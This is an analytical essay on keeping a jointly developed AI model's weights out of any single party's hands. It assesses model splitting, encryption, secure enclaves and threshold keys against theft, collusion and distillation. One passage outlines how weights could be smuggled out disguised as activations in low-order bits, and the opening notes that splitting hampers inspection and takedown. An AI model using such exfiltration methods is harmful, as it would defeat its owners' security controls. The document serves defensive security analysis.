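*Unextractable Protocol Models* ends by warning that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can examine the model in the usual way, for instance by looking for signs of unwanted behaviour in its activations. It also warns that people running a harmful service could use the method to avoid a takedown or a forensic investigation. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish continuous measurements.

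That may be enough for a small group of known partners, who could agree to run tests jointly and would each have a veto. To stop the model in an open pool, a regulator must shut down every copy of at least one stage, and strangers in other countries may be running those copies.

### What real training runs have achieved

Until recently, splitting a model into stages and training it over the internet seemed too slow to be practical. According to Pluralis' *A Third Path Protocol Learning*, all decentralised training efforts at the time gave every participant an identical copy of the model, because splitting it would have required too much traffic. Snewin calculates that for a model of Node0's size, sending one set of activations over a 100-megabit connection would take about five seconds, and a forward pass would take about three minutes.

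Node0 reduced the activations to about a hundredth of their size by restricting them to a small part of the space of possible values. Over more than three weeks, 303 participants with over 1,700 consumer graphics chips trained the model on 36 billion tokens, and its loss stayed close to that of a comparable model trained in one place. The main protection against bad participants was a check that their machines were running the right code, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification.

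Pluralis-8B, the 40-day run in 2026, used about 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues report that, with the same computing power, it processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a centralised system. Contributors could join only the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last itself. Since the first layers are probably the hardest to replace, this arrangement protected the company against copying better than an open competition for places would have. A central service also checked each machine before letting it in and chose its stage.

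Pluralis also supplied 92 per cent of the computing power and contributors 8 per cent, according to a May 2026 copy of the run's dashboard that Pluralis published. An honest majority would therefore have required Pluralis itself to be honest. The run also used AdamW, so the company could not have added the scrambling without changing the optimiser.

Pluralis-8B had another weakness that scrambling would not have fixed. Separate programs, called trainers, carried activations between stages, so they handled every stage's input and output. Yun and colleagues used this kind of data to replace missing layers with a single matrix. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a September 2026 test, with a 13-billion-parameter model and 62.4 billion tokens, in which the machines passed activations directly to one another.

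The largest model so far is Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it had 100 billion parameters in 16 stages, with three copies of each stage on 48 chips in five American data centres. It trained about 65 per cent as fast as it would have with all the chips in one place. The company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At 9,000 tokens a second, it would have taken about seven years to reach 2 trillion tokens, a reasonable amount for a model that size. The public could not take part. When Macrocosmos opened an earlier 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately under the load and deliberate attacks.

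These runs are still tiny by frontier standards. Pluralis-8B used roughly 2.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, about one forty-thousandth of the level at which Forethought's project would require members to seek approval. But communication may not get harder as models grow. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computing within them, so a wider model can use a slower connection for the same computing power. States that each host one stage in a large data centre would also have much faster and more reliable links than volunteers at home.

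## Running costs, and the alternatives: encryption, secure hardware and shared keys

Splitting a model adds almost no computation, because each layer does the same work wherever it runs, but it does add delay and traffic between the parties. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* called the communication overhead "manageable", but ruled out cryptography because its overhead was too high. Cryptography has become faster since that paper appeared in 2018, and AI chips now come with secure enclaves, so the comparison needs to be redone.

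### Bandwidth and delay

Suppose two countries train a model whose layers pass on 16,384 numbers for each token, as in Llama 3 405B, at two bytes per number. Each token then sends 32,768 bytes across the boundary. Over a run of 10 trillion tokens that comes to about 328 petabytes, and if the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the link has to carry

32,768 × 10¹³ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 38 billion bytes per second

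or about 300 gigabits per second. The gradients coming back take up the same amount in the other direction. Every boundary between parties needs such a link, so six parties in a chain need five of them.

A home connection of 100 megabits per second is about 3,000 times too slow for this, which is why the volunteer projects had to compress their activations. For a government or a large company, the required bandwidth is a fairly ordinary purchase. A modern long-distance fibre carries dozens of wavelengths of light, each at 400 gigabits per second or more. If the hundredfold compression in Node0 also worked at this size, which nobody has shown, 3 gigabits per second would be enough.

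Delay matters less than bandwidth during training, because the parties can keep many batches in progress at once, with Bob working on one while the next is in transit. Machines still sit idle some of the time, and a breakdown at one site stops the others. The Pluralis and Macrocosmos runs reached a little under two-thirds of the speed of a centralised system, so a split run might need about one and a half times as much machine time. The slowdown should be smaller over dedicated links between large data centres.

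When the parties run the finished model, network delay limits its speed, because each token needs its own round trip between Alice and Bob. If the round trip takes 100 milliseconds, one stream of text cannot exceed 10 tokens a second, however fast the chips are. Better equipment won't help much, because light in glass travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between machines 10,000 kilometres apart takes at least 100 milliseconds. Between London and New York, the round trip takes about 70 milliseconds, which allows 14 tokens a second. With more than two parties, the delays on all the links add up.

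Ten tokens a second is still faster than most people read, but a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first would take more than half an hour to begin its answer. The limit applies to each stream separately, so the parties could serve 10,000 users at once, producing 100,000 tokens a second in total, over a link of about 26 gigabits per second. They could also speed up each stream with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. If each pass produced three tokens on average, one stream would run at 30 tokens a second.

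The parties could get rid of the delay by putting their machines in neighbouring buildings, but they would lose some of the protection that distance provides, because one government could then seize both.

### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation divides each number in the model, so nobody holds a readable weight. Suppose a weight is 7 and the parties keep only the last two digits of every result. Alice's share is a random number, 62, and Bob's is 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which ends in 07. Alice would have been just as likely to hold 62 if the weight had been 8 or 93, so her share gives her no information about it. Bob's share gives him none either. *MPCache* (2025) describes the same scheme with 64-bit numbers.

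Addition is easy because Alice and Bob can each add their own shares without sending anything. If a second secret number, 5, is split into 90 for Alice and 15 for Bob, Alice's two shares add up to 52 and Bob's to 60, keeping only the last two digits. Together these make 112, or 12, which is 7 + 5.

To multiply two secret numbers, x and y, the parties have to exchange messages, because the product includes terms that mix Alice's shares with Bob's. The usual method uses three numbers prepared in advance, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. The parties hold all three as shares. They reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which give nothing away because a and b are random, and then use

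xy = c + db + ea + de

With x = 7, y = 5, a = 3 and b = 9, this gives c = 27, d = 4 and e = −4, and the product is 27 + 36 − 12 − 16 = 35. Since d and e are now public, each party can work out its own share of the answer. The parties need fresh random numbers for every multiplication. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) assumes a dealer who prepares this kind of material beforehand. A dealer who secretly told Bob the value of a would let him calculate x, so the parties must trust the dealer too.

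When a language model is run this way, functions that require comparing numbers or taking exponentials, which an ordinary chip does almost instantly, take longer than the billions of multiplications needed for each token. *SecureRouter* (2026) reports that these functions account for over 77 per cent of the time. BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, normally takes less than a second but can take more than 60 seconds this way.

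In return, the parties get a much better guarantee than splitting offers. A partner that leaves takes only random numbers, so the completion hardness is 1. The guarantee fails if enough parties combine their shares. With additive shares, all of them must collude, but in the common three-party designs any two can reconstruct everything. Most of these systems also depend on the parties being "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. That assumption is hard to justify for a government suspected of planning to break a treaty. Protocols that withstand active cheating exist, but they are more expensive to run.

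### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, one machine can do the whole calculation on numbers it cannot read. If E(x) and E(y) are the encrypted forms of two numbers, the machine can turn them into E(x + y) or E(xy) without the key. The parties could encrypt the weights, divide the decryption key among themselves and let anybody host the model. The host would get an encrypted answer, which would be unreadable until each party had applied its part of the key.

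The parties would have to be careful about what they decrypt, because a dishonest host could send them an encrypted piece of the weights and claim it was an answer. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that this kind of encryption keeps the data confidential but does not show that the host did the right calculation. The parties would need another way to check the calculation, which would add to the cost.

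The method is slow partly because it supports so few operations. In CKKS, the scheme that most of the recent work uses, a machine can add, multiply and shift encrypted numbers, and has to approximate everything else with polynomials. Encrypted numbers can also go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the machine must refresh them by a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 refreshes to process one prompt of 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B.

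### What the cryptography costs now

In 2018 Martic and colleagues cited overheads of more than 24 times for each multiplication in multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times in homomorphic encryption. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, put the slowdown for the best encrypted deep learning at about 100 times, based on work from 2019 to 2023. These figures are not good evidence of steady progress, because they depend heavily on what the encrypted version is compared with. On one Nvidia B200 chip, Jayashankar and colleagues took 241 seconds to process a 128-token prompt under encryption. The unencrypted model took 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.02 seconds on the B200, so the slowdown is about 160 times compared with the processor and 12,000 times compared with the B200. The second figure is the relevant one for partners choosing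 between encryption and a split model, because they would run the split model on the same chips.

Progress has still been quick. Jayashankar and colleagues cut the time to 43 seconds with eight B200s. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut it to 21.6 seconds on eight cheaper chips, and reports that a rival system, Sylph, takes 20. On a single H100, *TurboFHE* took 94.5 seconds, compared with 370 for Jayashankar and colleagues.

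These times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the answer takes just under 100 seconds per token with the same 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a page of 500 tokens would take nearly 14 hours.

Multiparty computation is no faster at this size. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure hosted models, reports that PUMA, the first such system to run a 7-billion-parameter model, took about five minutes per token. It used three parties and relied on all of them to follow the protocol. *Comet* (2025) gives a similar figure for Llama2-7B, more than 60 minutes for 16 tokens after a 512-token prompt. Communication took up over 90 per cent of that time, even on a 5-gigabit-per-second link. Parties on different continents would probably be much slower, because messages would have to cross an ocean many times in every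 layer. The latest improvements are modest by comparison. Ma and colleagues made BERT and GPT-style models run 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the previous best system of their type, with 9 to 16 per cent less communication.

The homomorphic results also solve a different problem from the one partners have. In the systems of Jayashankar and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, the server holds the weights in readable form, and the encryption protects only the user's question. That suits a hospital sending patient records to an AI company, but partners who share a model need the weights encrypted. The machine would then have to multiply encrypted numbers together in nearly every layer, and *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that this takes substantially more computation than the other basic operations.

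Memory would be a problem too. The 8 billion weights normally take up 16 gigabytes. In the form that Jayashankar and colleagues' calculation requires, they take up 112 terabytes, which the system compresses to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repetition in the data. Properly encrypted weights look random, so this compression wouldn't work on them. A different layout might avoid some of the expansion, but the published times are best treated as a lower limit on how long the model would take to run under shared governance.

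### Training on encrypted numbers

Training a large model under encryption is still too slow to be practical. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed 650 seconds to fine-tune a two-layer BERT-type model with a batch of 16 examples, which was eight times as fast as the previous best. They trained only some small matrices added to the model, and left the main weights fixed and readable. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained an entire network under encryption, but only a tiny one that reads handwritten digits. Ten passes through 4,800 images took 49 minutes. The network's accuracy was 90.35 per cent, almost the same as the 90.41 per cent of an unencrypted copy.

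Training a model under encryption is still far from practical. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. At the *TurboFHE* speed of 128 tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100, a rough calculation suggests that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days would take about 2.6 million H100s. That is more than twice the United States' entire stock in October 2025, as counted by Abecassis and colleagues. Without encryption, it would take about 140. The gap is wider than for a single prompt because unencrypted computation is most efficient on the large batches used in training. Processing many texts together might reduce the encrypted computation several-fold, but the estimate leaves out the extra computation needed if the weights are encrypted too, and the model is far smaller than any that partners would want to share.

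So the premise that stronger methods cost too much still holds for both kinds of cryptography. If they keep improving at the recent rate, running an encrypted model could become affordable within some years, at least for work that can wait overnight. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest uses of this sort, such as searching a company's files for a lawsuit. But partners who could afford to run an encrypted model would still have to train it first, and whoever holds the readable weights during training can keep them. The partners might train it as a split model and encrypt each part afterwards, but then the security of the split would still matter.

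### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner should not be able to read it, even with full control of the operating system. Partners could use an enclave to run a shared model as follows.

1. They agree on a program that runs the model only when it receives enough signed approvals, and never releases the weights.
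2. The host loads the program into an enclave.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
4. Each party checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends its part of the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The program assembles the model and runs it whenever the parties approve.

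Attestation is evidence that a genuine chip is running a particular program. It doesn't show whether the program has mistakes or who can enter the room where the chip is. Reuel and colleagues listed this use of enclaves as an open problem and, at the time, described it as hypothetical. Nvidia's H100 had an enclave, but it was unclear whether the chip could reliably prove its identity or what data it was processing. Most enclaves also couldn't extend across several AI chips, and any frontier model needs several.

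Enclaves slow a model very little compared with cryptography. *SpliTEE* (2026) tested models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. An ordinary processor took about 14 times as long as an unprotected GPU with an enclave and 13 times as long without one, so the enclave itself added only about 8 per cent. *SecureInfer* (2025) keeps the sensitive parts of the calculation in a processor's enclave and sends the rest to a GPU, which takes 2.06 times as long as using the GPU alone. When the enclave is on the GPU itself, published benchmarks have generally found slowdowns below 10 per cent for large language models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested Llama2 7B in enclaves on both kinds of chip, calls them the only pragmatic way to protect a language model while it runs.

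That may be right for a company that rents computers from a reputable cloud provider. The provider's staff might be tempted to look at the weights, but the provider has little reason to take its own servers apart. In a joint project, the host may be the party the others are worried about, and it can physically tamper with the machines in its building.

In October 2025, university researchers published several attacks on the enclaves of the main processor makers, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The attacks required physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment. Some exposed the secret keys meant to guarantee attestation. The TEE.fail researchers found that exposing these keys also undermined Nvidia's GPU enclaves, which depend on the processor next to them. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves do not claim to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

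A host that could forge attestations could pass off an unprotected machine as a secure one, without having to break into anything while the other parties were watching. They would find the signature valid and send their weights. A single deception would expose the whole model, since the enclave receives all of it. Chip makers may fix particular weaknesses, but a state with its own laboratories and years to work in private is a much more capable attacker than a university group with a small budget.

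The parties could keep the host away from the hardware, for example by putting the machines in a neutral country with inspectors from every member. They could also enclose the chips in packaging that shows signs of tampering or erases their data when opened. Reuel and colleagues note that powerful AI chips are hard to seal this way because they need a lot of cooling and very fast external connections. They also note that there is little evidence about how well such packaging works in practice.

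Enclaves seem more useful in addition to splitting than in place of it. Suppose each party hosts one stage of the model in an enclave that hides the weights even from that party. A party that broke into its own enclave would get only its own stage, which it would already have under ordinary splitting. The enclaves would also make it harder for a thief or a dishonest employee to copy any stage.

### Threshold keys

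A threshold key lets a set number of parties unlock something together, while any smaller group learns nothing. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. Somebody picks a random slope, 3, and draws the line

y = 5 + 3x

The secret is the value at x = 0. The first party gets the value at x = 1, which is 8, the second gets 11 and the third gets 14. Any two of these points determine the line. For example, the first and third parties can see that y rises by 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. The first party alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, so the secret could be 1 with a slope of 7, or 6 with a slope of 2, among other possibilities. Real systems use modular arithmetic, as in the example with Alice and Bob, so that every possible secret is equally consistent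 with a single share.

Larger groups use a curve instead of a line. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the general rule that a polynomial of degree t requires t + 1 shares. Forethought's two-thirds rule for nine founders would need six shares, and therefore a polynomial of degree five. The method costs almost nothing, because the parties encrypt the weights in the normal way and divide only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long.

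Unlike strict splitting, a threshold key also still works if a share is lost. But it protects the weights only in storage. As in Forethought's proposal, somebody has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machine where this happens can keep a copy.

Once an unencrypted copy of the weights exists, the parties can't prevent its use by refusing permission, so in practice they control only the first use of the model. The owner of the machines used for training could also have copied the weights before they were encrypted.

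The ways around this use the other methods. If the parties release the key only to an enclave, they depend on the enclave's security. If they use the key to decrypt the answers of a homomorphically encrypted model, they have to wait 100 seconds or more for each token.

A threshold key is still a good way to protect backups of a split model. Alice could encrypt a copy of her layers and divide the key among three institutions that both she and Bob trust, so that any two could restore the layers after an accident. The backup wouldn't help Bob get the whole model unless he persuaded two of the three to cooperate. Any arrangement that lets some of the parties act without the rest carries the same kind of risk, because a group large enough to run the model legitimately can usually also take it.

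| Method | Protection in storage | Protection in use | Overhead | Remaining trust | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model splitting | Each party can read only its own part | The same | Little extra computing; about 300 gigabits per second at each boundary in the training example; one round trip per token | That rebuilding the missing part stays expensive | All, or t of n if the parts overlap |
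| Secure multiparty computation | Shares look random | The same | Minutes per token at 7 billion parameters; training large models is out of reach | That too few parties collude to rebuild the weights, and usually that all follow the protocol | All or t of n, depending on the type of share |
| Homomorphic encryption with a divided key | Encrypted | Encrypted | Up to 100 seconds per token at 8 billion parameters, and more if the weights are encrypted too; training large models is out of reach | That key holders decrypt only genuine answers | All or t of n, depending on how they divide the key |
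| Secure enclave | Encrypted outside the chip | Hidden from the host unless it breaks the hardware | Roughly 10 per cent, or a doubling in mixed designs | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access | All or t of n, as the program requires |
| Threshold key | Encrypted | None | Almost none | Whoever runs the decrypted model | t of n, but only until the first decryption |

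## Theft, collusion and copying through queries

Completion hardness is only an upper limit on how much protection splitting gives, because theft, collusion between partners, or training an imitation on the model's answers could each cost much less than retraining.

### An outside thief

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explains why a thief would want the weights. Reproducing a leading model requires computing power, data and training methods, but a thief with the weights needs only the model's design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

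A thief who steals one share of a split model still needs the data, the methods and a large cluster to rebuild the rest. A criminal gang is unlikely to have these, but a rival developer or a government may, and could find a single share nearly as useful as a partner would.

Suppose three parties hold one share each, and each has a probability p of 10 per cent of suffering a breach in any year, independently of the others. The chances in one year are

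all three breached: p³ = 0.1 per cent

at least two: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 2.8 per cent

at least one: 1 − (1 − p)³ = 27.1 per cent

A single company holding the whole model with the same security would have a 10 per cent chance of having it stolen. Splitting is therefore a hundred times safer if the thief needs all three shares, and about three and a half times safer if two are enough to rebuild the model. If one share is enough, splitting nearly triples the risk, because the thief has three places to try. How much splitting protects against theft depends on how hard the missing parts are to rebuild.

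The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, since developers don't publish their breach rates. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked.

The yearly figures also make the split look safer than it is, because a thief can collect the shares of a finished model over several years. Changing the shares every year would force the thief to get them all in the same year, if shares from different years are hard to realign. Long and colleagues propose changing them much more often.

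| What the thief needs | One year | Five years | Five years, with shares changed annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model from a single holder | 10% | 41% | Does not apply |
| All three shares | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Any two shares | 2.8% | 36.6% | 13.2% |
| Any one share | 27.1% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

If a thief needs only two shares, the split has lost most of its advantage over a single holder after five years. From the seventh year it is worse than a single holder, because by then each holder is more likely than not to have had a breach. Few models stay valuable for that long, but partners who expect theirs to should keep changing the shares or choose a split in which a thief needs all of them.

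### Shared weaknesses and spare copies

These calculations assume that breaches at different partners are independent. In practice, the partners will probably buy the same chips, and they have to run compatible software to train a model together. If they all install an update that an attacker has tampered with, the attacker gets into every site at once.

Even a small risk common to all holders can greatly increase the chance of losing every share. If each of three holders has a 10 per cent risk a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three shares is 0.1 per cent. If 2 percentage points of each holder's risk instead come from a flaw that exposes all three together, such as one from a shared supplier, that chance rises to 2.1 per cent, about twenty times as much. The chance of losing at least two shares rises only from 2.8 to 3.9 per cent. A shared supplier therefore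 does the most to weaken the arrangement that seems safest, in which a thief needs all three shares.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several suppliers for critical components where the market allows it. It also recommends encrypting every link between sites with two devices in series, from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Partners who split a model could apply the same idea by having each site review and build the shared software for itself. Avoiding a shared chip maker would be harder, because few companies make chips that can train a frontier model.

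Backups also add to the risk. If each partner keeps a spare copy of its share at another site, and that site has its own 10 per cent risk, the chance that a given share leaks in a year rises to 19 per cent. The chance that a thief gets all three shares is then 0.7 per cent, seven times the figure without backups, and the chance of getting at least two is 9.5 per cent. A single holder would presumably keep a backup too, and face the same 19 per cent risk. Still, the partners lose much of what they gained by splitting the model unless they protect the spare copies at least as well as the originals, for instance with a threshold key.

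### One partner, or several together

A partner already has one share, so it has better odds than an outside thief. With three holders and the same 10 per cent risk, a partner that needs both of the other shares has a 1 per cent chance a year of getting them, ten times the outsider's chance. If it needs only one of them, the chance is 19 per cent. These figures are probably too low for a partner that tries, because its engineers know the system, talk to the other sites every day and may have written some of the code that runs there.

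Partners who collude may not need to break in anywhere. Two out of three can exchange copies of their shares, which leaves them missing only a third of the model, and they can split the cost of rebuilding it. The joint service can keep running while they do this. The third partner would still receive activations and return results as usual, and might learn of the deal only when a second copy of the model came into use.

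The risk of collusion depends on who the partners are, so no breach rate can describe it. Five of the nine founders in Forethought's proposed project belong to the Five Eyes. If those five acted together, a model split into nine equal parts would give the other four founders little more protection than one split into five. Partners who want protection from collusion should give shares to parties with conflicting interests, even though such parties will find it harder to agree on anything else.

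An organisation's usual precaution is to require two people for any sensitive action and to rotate the duty, so that no pair works together long enough to start conspiring. Partners can't rotate the shares this way, because each would eventually have held the whole model. But they could require one of the two people at each site to come from another partner. That would make secret copying harder, though it would also let a possible rival's employee into the building.

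### What partners see

The partners also have information that outsiders lack, above all the activations and gradients that pass between them. A partner that saved the activations going into and out of a stage it lacks can train a replacement stage to match them, instead of retraining the whole model to predict text.

This could save computation in two ways. The partner does not have to run its own layers while it trains the new ones, and each example contains far more information. A correct next token is one choice out of perhaps 128,000, which takes 17 bits. The activations for that token, in a model the width of Llama 3 405B, are 16,384 numbers, or about 262,000 bits. Many of those bits are redundant or noise, so the saving would be much less than proportional, but the partner would probably need fewer examples.

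A partner's position in the chain affects how much it learns about the others. Bob has complete examples of what Alice's stage does. Alice sees less of Bob's stage, although she can learn something about how his layers respond from the gradients he sends back during training. In a chain of three, the middle partner can learn the most, because it sees the first partner's output and the last partner's input.

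A partner could easily store the activations it receives. At 32,768 bytes per token, those for 100 billion tokens fill 3.3 petabytes, or about 160 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The partner would want only the activations from the end of training, because earlier ones came from weights that have since changed. After training, every query that passes through the finished model provides another exact example. The partners could agree to delete these records, but none of them could check that the others had done so. Encryption does not help, because the recipient must read the activations to use them.

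Martic and colleagues did not test whether an insider could use recorded activations to rebuild the missing part of a model. Later evidence is mixed. Yun and colleagues used recorded activations to fill a gap in the middle of a model with very few resources. Huang and colleagues failed to match the output of the first layers, but they used very little data. Until someone tests this at length with billions of tokens, partners should assume that completion hardness measured without activations overstates the difficulty for an insider who kept them.

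Partners also learn how the model was made. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways this know-how can leak and note that a brief conversation may be enough to pass it on. Their main advice is to divide the knowledge among people who each need only part of it. A joint project could try this, for example by having one partner prepare the data and another design the training method. But engineers training a model together must explain a lot to each other, and partners paying for a project usually expect to learn from it.

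### The operator of the data centre

Splitting a model does not protect it from an operator that runs all the machines. Three firms might each rent computers for their own stage of the model and sign contracts that forbid copying, without noticing that all three had chosen the same cloud company. That company would have physical access to the whole model, and so would a government that could give it orders. Secure enclaves would be a weak safeguard, because the operator could attack them physically.

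The partners therefore need different operators, preferably in different countries, and should check who owns the buildings as well as who rents the machines. The same precautions apply to any service that handles every stage, such as the checkpoint store in the Pluralis-8B run.

### What the security standards ask

In 2024, RAND introduced five security levels for model weights, which developers and researchers now use widely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises them by the attacker each level can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who take easy opportunities, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most of the ordinary operations run by the leading state agencies, and SL5 those agencies' top-priority operations.

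Thiergart and colleagues' draft, published in March 2026 by the non-profit SL5 Task Force, describes the attacker at the highest level as the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could also afford to rebuild a model, since the $400 million barrier in the earlier example is less than half that budget. A state would choose whichever method was cheaper, quicker or less likely to cause a scandal.

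The draft would keep the weights in special enclosures on a network with no outside connections. Two people with the highest clearance must be present wherever someone could reach the protected systems, and only approved, signed programs may run near the weights. The last defence is a hardware limit on outgoing data. If the limit is low enough, even an attacker who controls the machines inside would take too long to send the weights out.

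Splitting a model between sites conflicts with these rules. The draft requires each enclosure to lie within one building and bars direct network connections between enclosures. Anything above the data limit must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training across several sites. They speculate that sites could exchange gradients once a day by courier. That would suit sites that each have a full copy of the model, but partners holding different stages must exchange activations at every step.

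The data limit would be useless on such a link. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the output that has to leave the building, but in the earlier example of split training, the activations come to 328 petabytes, about 400,000 times the size of the weights. A link that carries 38 billion bytes per second could transmit half of a 405-billion-parameter model in 11 seconds. If an agent of Bob's got a program onto Alice's machines, the program could send him her weights disguised as activations. Even if it replaced only the last of every 16 bits, where rounding errors would hide the change, it could send her whole share in about three minutes.

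Alice could defend herself by recalculating a sample of the activations on separate machines, or by rounding the activations more coarsely before they leave, which would erase anything hidden in the last bits. Both defenses might work, but neither gives her as simple a guarantee as a slow cable does.

Most partners could not meet the standard even without this conflict. Volunteers with graphics cards at home fall far short of it, and a carmaker would find even SL3 hard to reach. The AI companies do not meet it yet either. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. The SL5 Task Force hopes only to make the top level possible by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers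 who have few resources.

Governments have one advantage in vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can do it well enough against hostile states without official help. The bridge powers could vet their own citizens, but each would have to trust the others' vetting, and the weakest site matters a great deal if one or two shares are enough to rebuild the model. Vetting also doesn't prevent loyal employees from copying the model on their own government's orders.

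### Copying through queries

Someone who can only ask a model questions may still get much of its value through distillation, which means training another model on the answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a February 2026 letter to a US congressional committee, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had since gone beyond copying a model's written reasoning. It described pipelines that also generated new training data, cleaned it and used it for further rounds of training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

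The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

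By September the numbers were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese developers and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It attributed 23 million to Moonshot in the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Two days before Anthropic published its accusations, American agencies had made similar ones against six companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), claims that distillation is the core of those companies' strategy and greatly reduces the time and money they need.

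These are accusations by a competitor and its government. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions about the February claims when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic has also long argued for export controls against China, and some of the rise may come from better detection. But the scale is believable because copying this much is cheap. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total of 151 billion tokens would cost about $7.6 million at $50 per million, the price Exame gives for Anthropic's Fable model. That is less than 2 per cent of what Grok 4 cost to train. Answers ten times as long would cost $76 million, still far below the cost of a new frontier model.

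The copier does not get the original's weights, and needs a reasonably good model of its own to train. The copy learns to behave like the original on the kinds of questions the copier asked, and may do much worse on other kinds. It may also lack the original's safeguards. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Fox News that distillation mainly captures what a model learns from reinforcement learning after its basic training. He called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic could not measure them precisely. So nobody outside these companies can say how close the copies came, and it would be wrong to treat the $7.6 million as the price of an equivalent model.

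Distillation and rebuilding work better together for a partner, which starts with half of the original's trained weights and can retrain the rest on the joint model's answers. These answers are better retraining material than ordinary data, as Shrestha and colleagues found with pruned models. The partner can also collect them openly. If the joint service produces 100,000 tokens a second and a partner is entitled to half, its ordinary use will yield 151 billion tokens in 35 days, which is more text than NVIDIA used to repair Llama 3.1 8B after removing half of its layers.

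### Limits, monitoring and altered answers

Developers defend themselves mainly by limiting queries and looking for suspicious customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists Anthropic's measures, which include tools to spot coordinated accounts and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and stricter identity checks for accounts that claim to belong to students, researchers or start-ups. Such monitoring can work, as when Anthropic connected Alibaba's 3,500 accounts because they all used the same fixed instruction.

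More careful copiers are harder to catch. The Hacker News describes resellers that mix copying with unrelated customers' requests and replace each banned account with a new one, and one such network managed over 20,000 accounts at once. According to Infobae, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them the replies, so the questions were genuine. Stronger protection on one model may also just lead copiers to switch to another. Z.ai reportedly gave up on Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were too hard to get past.

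Splitting a model makes monitoring somewhat easier because every query passes through every stage. Each partner can count the tokens and refuse to process more than the agreed number. No partner can query the model in secret unless it already has the whole model. But a quota low enough to prevent distillation would also prevent the partners from getting much use out of a model they paid for.

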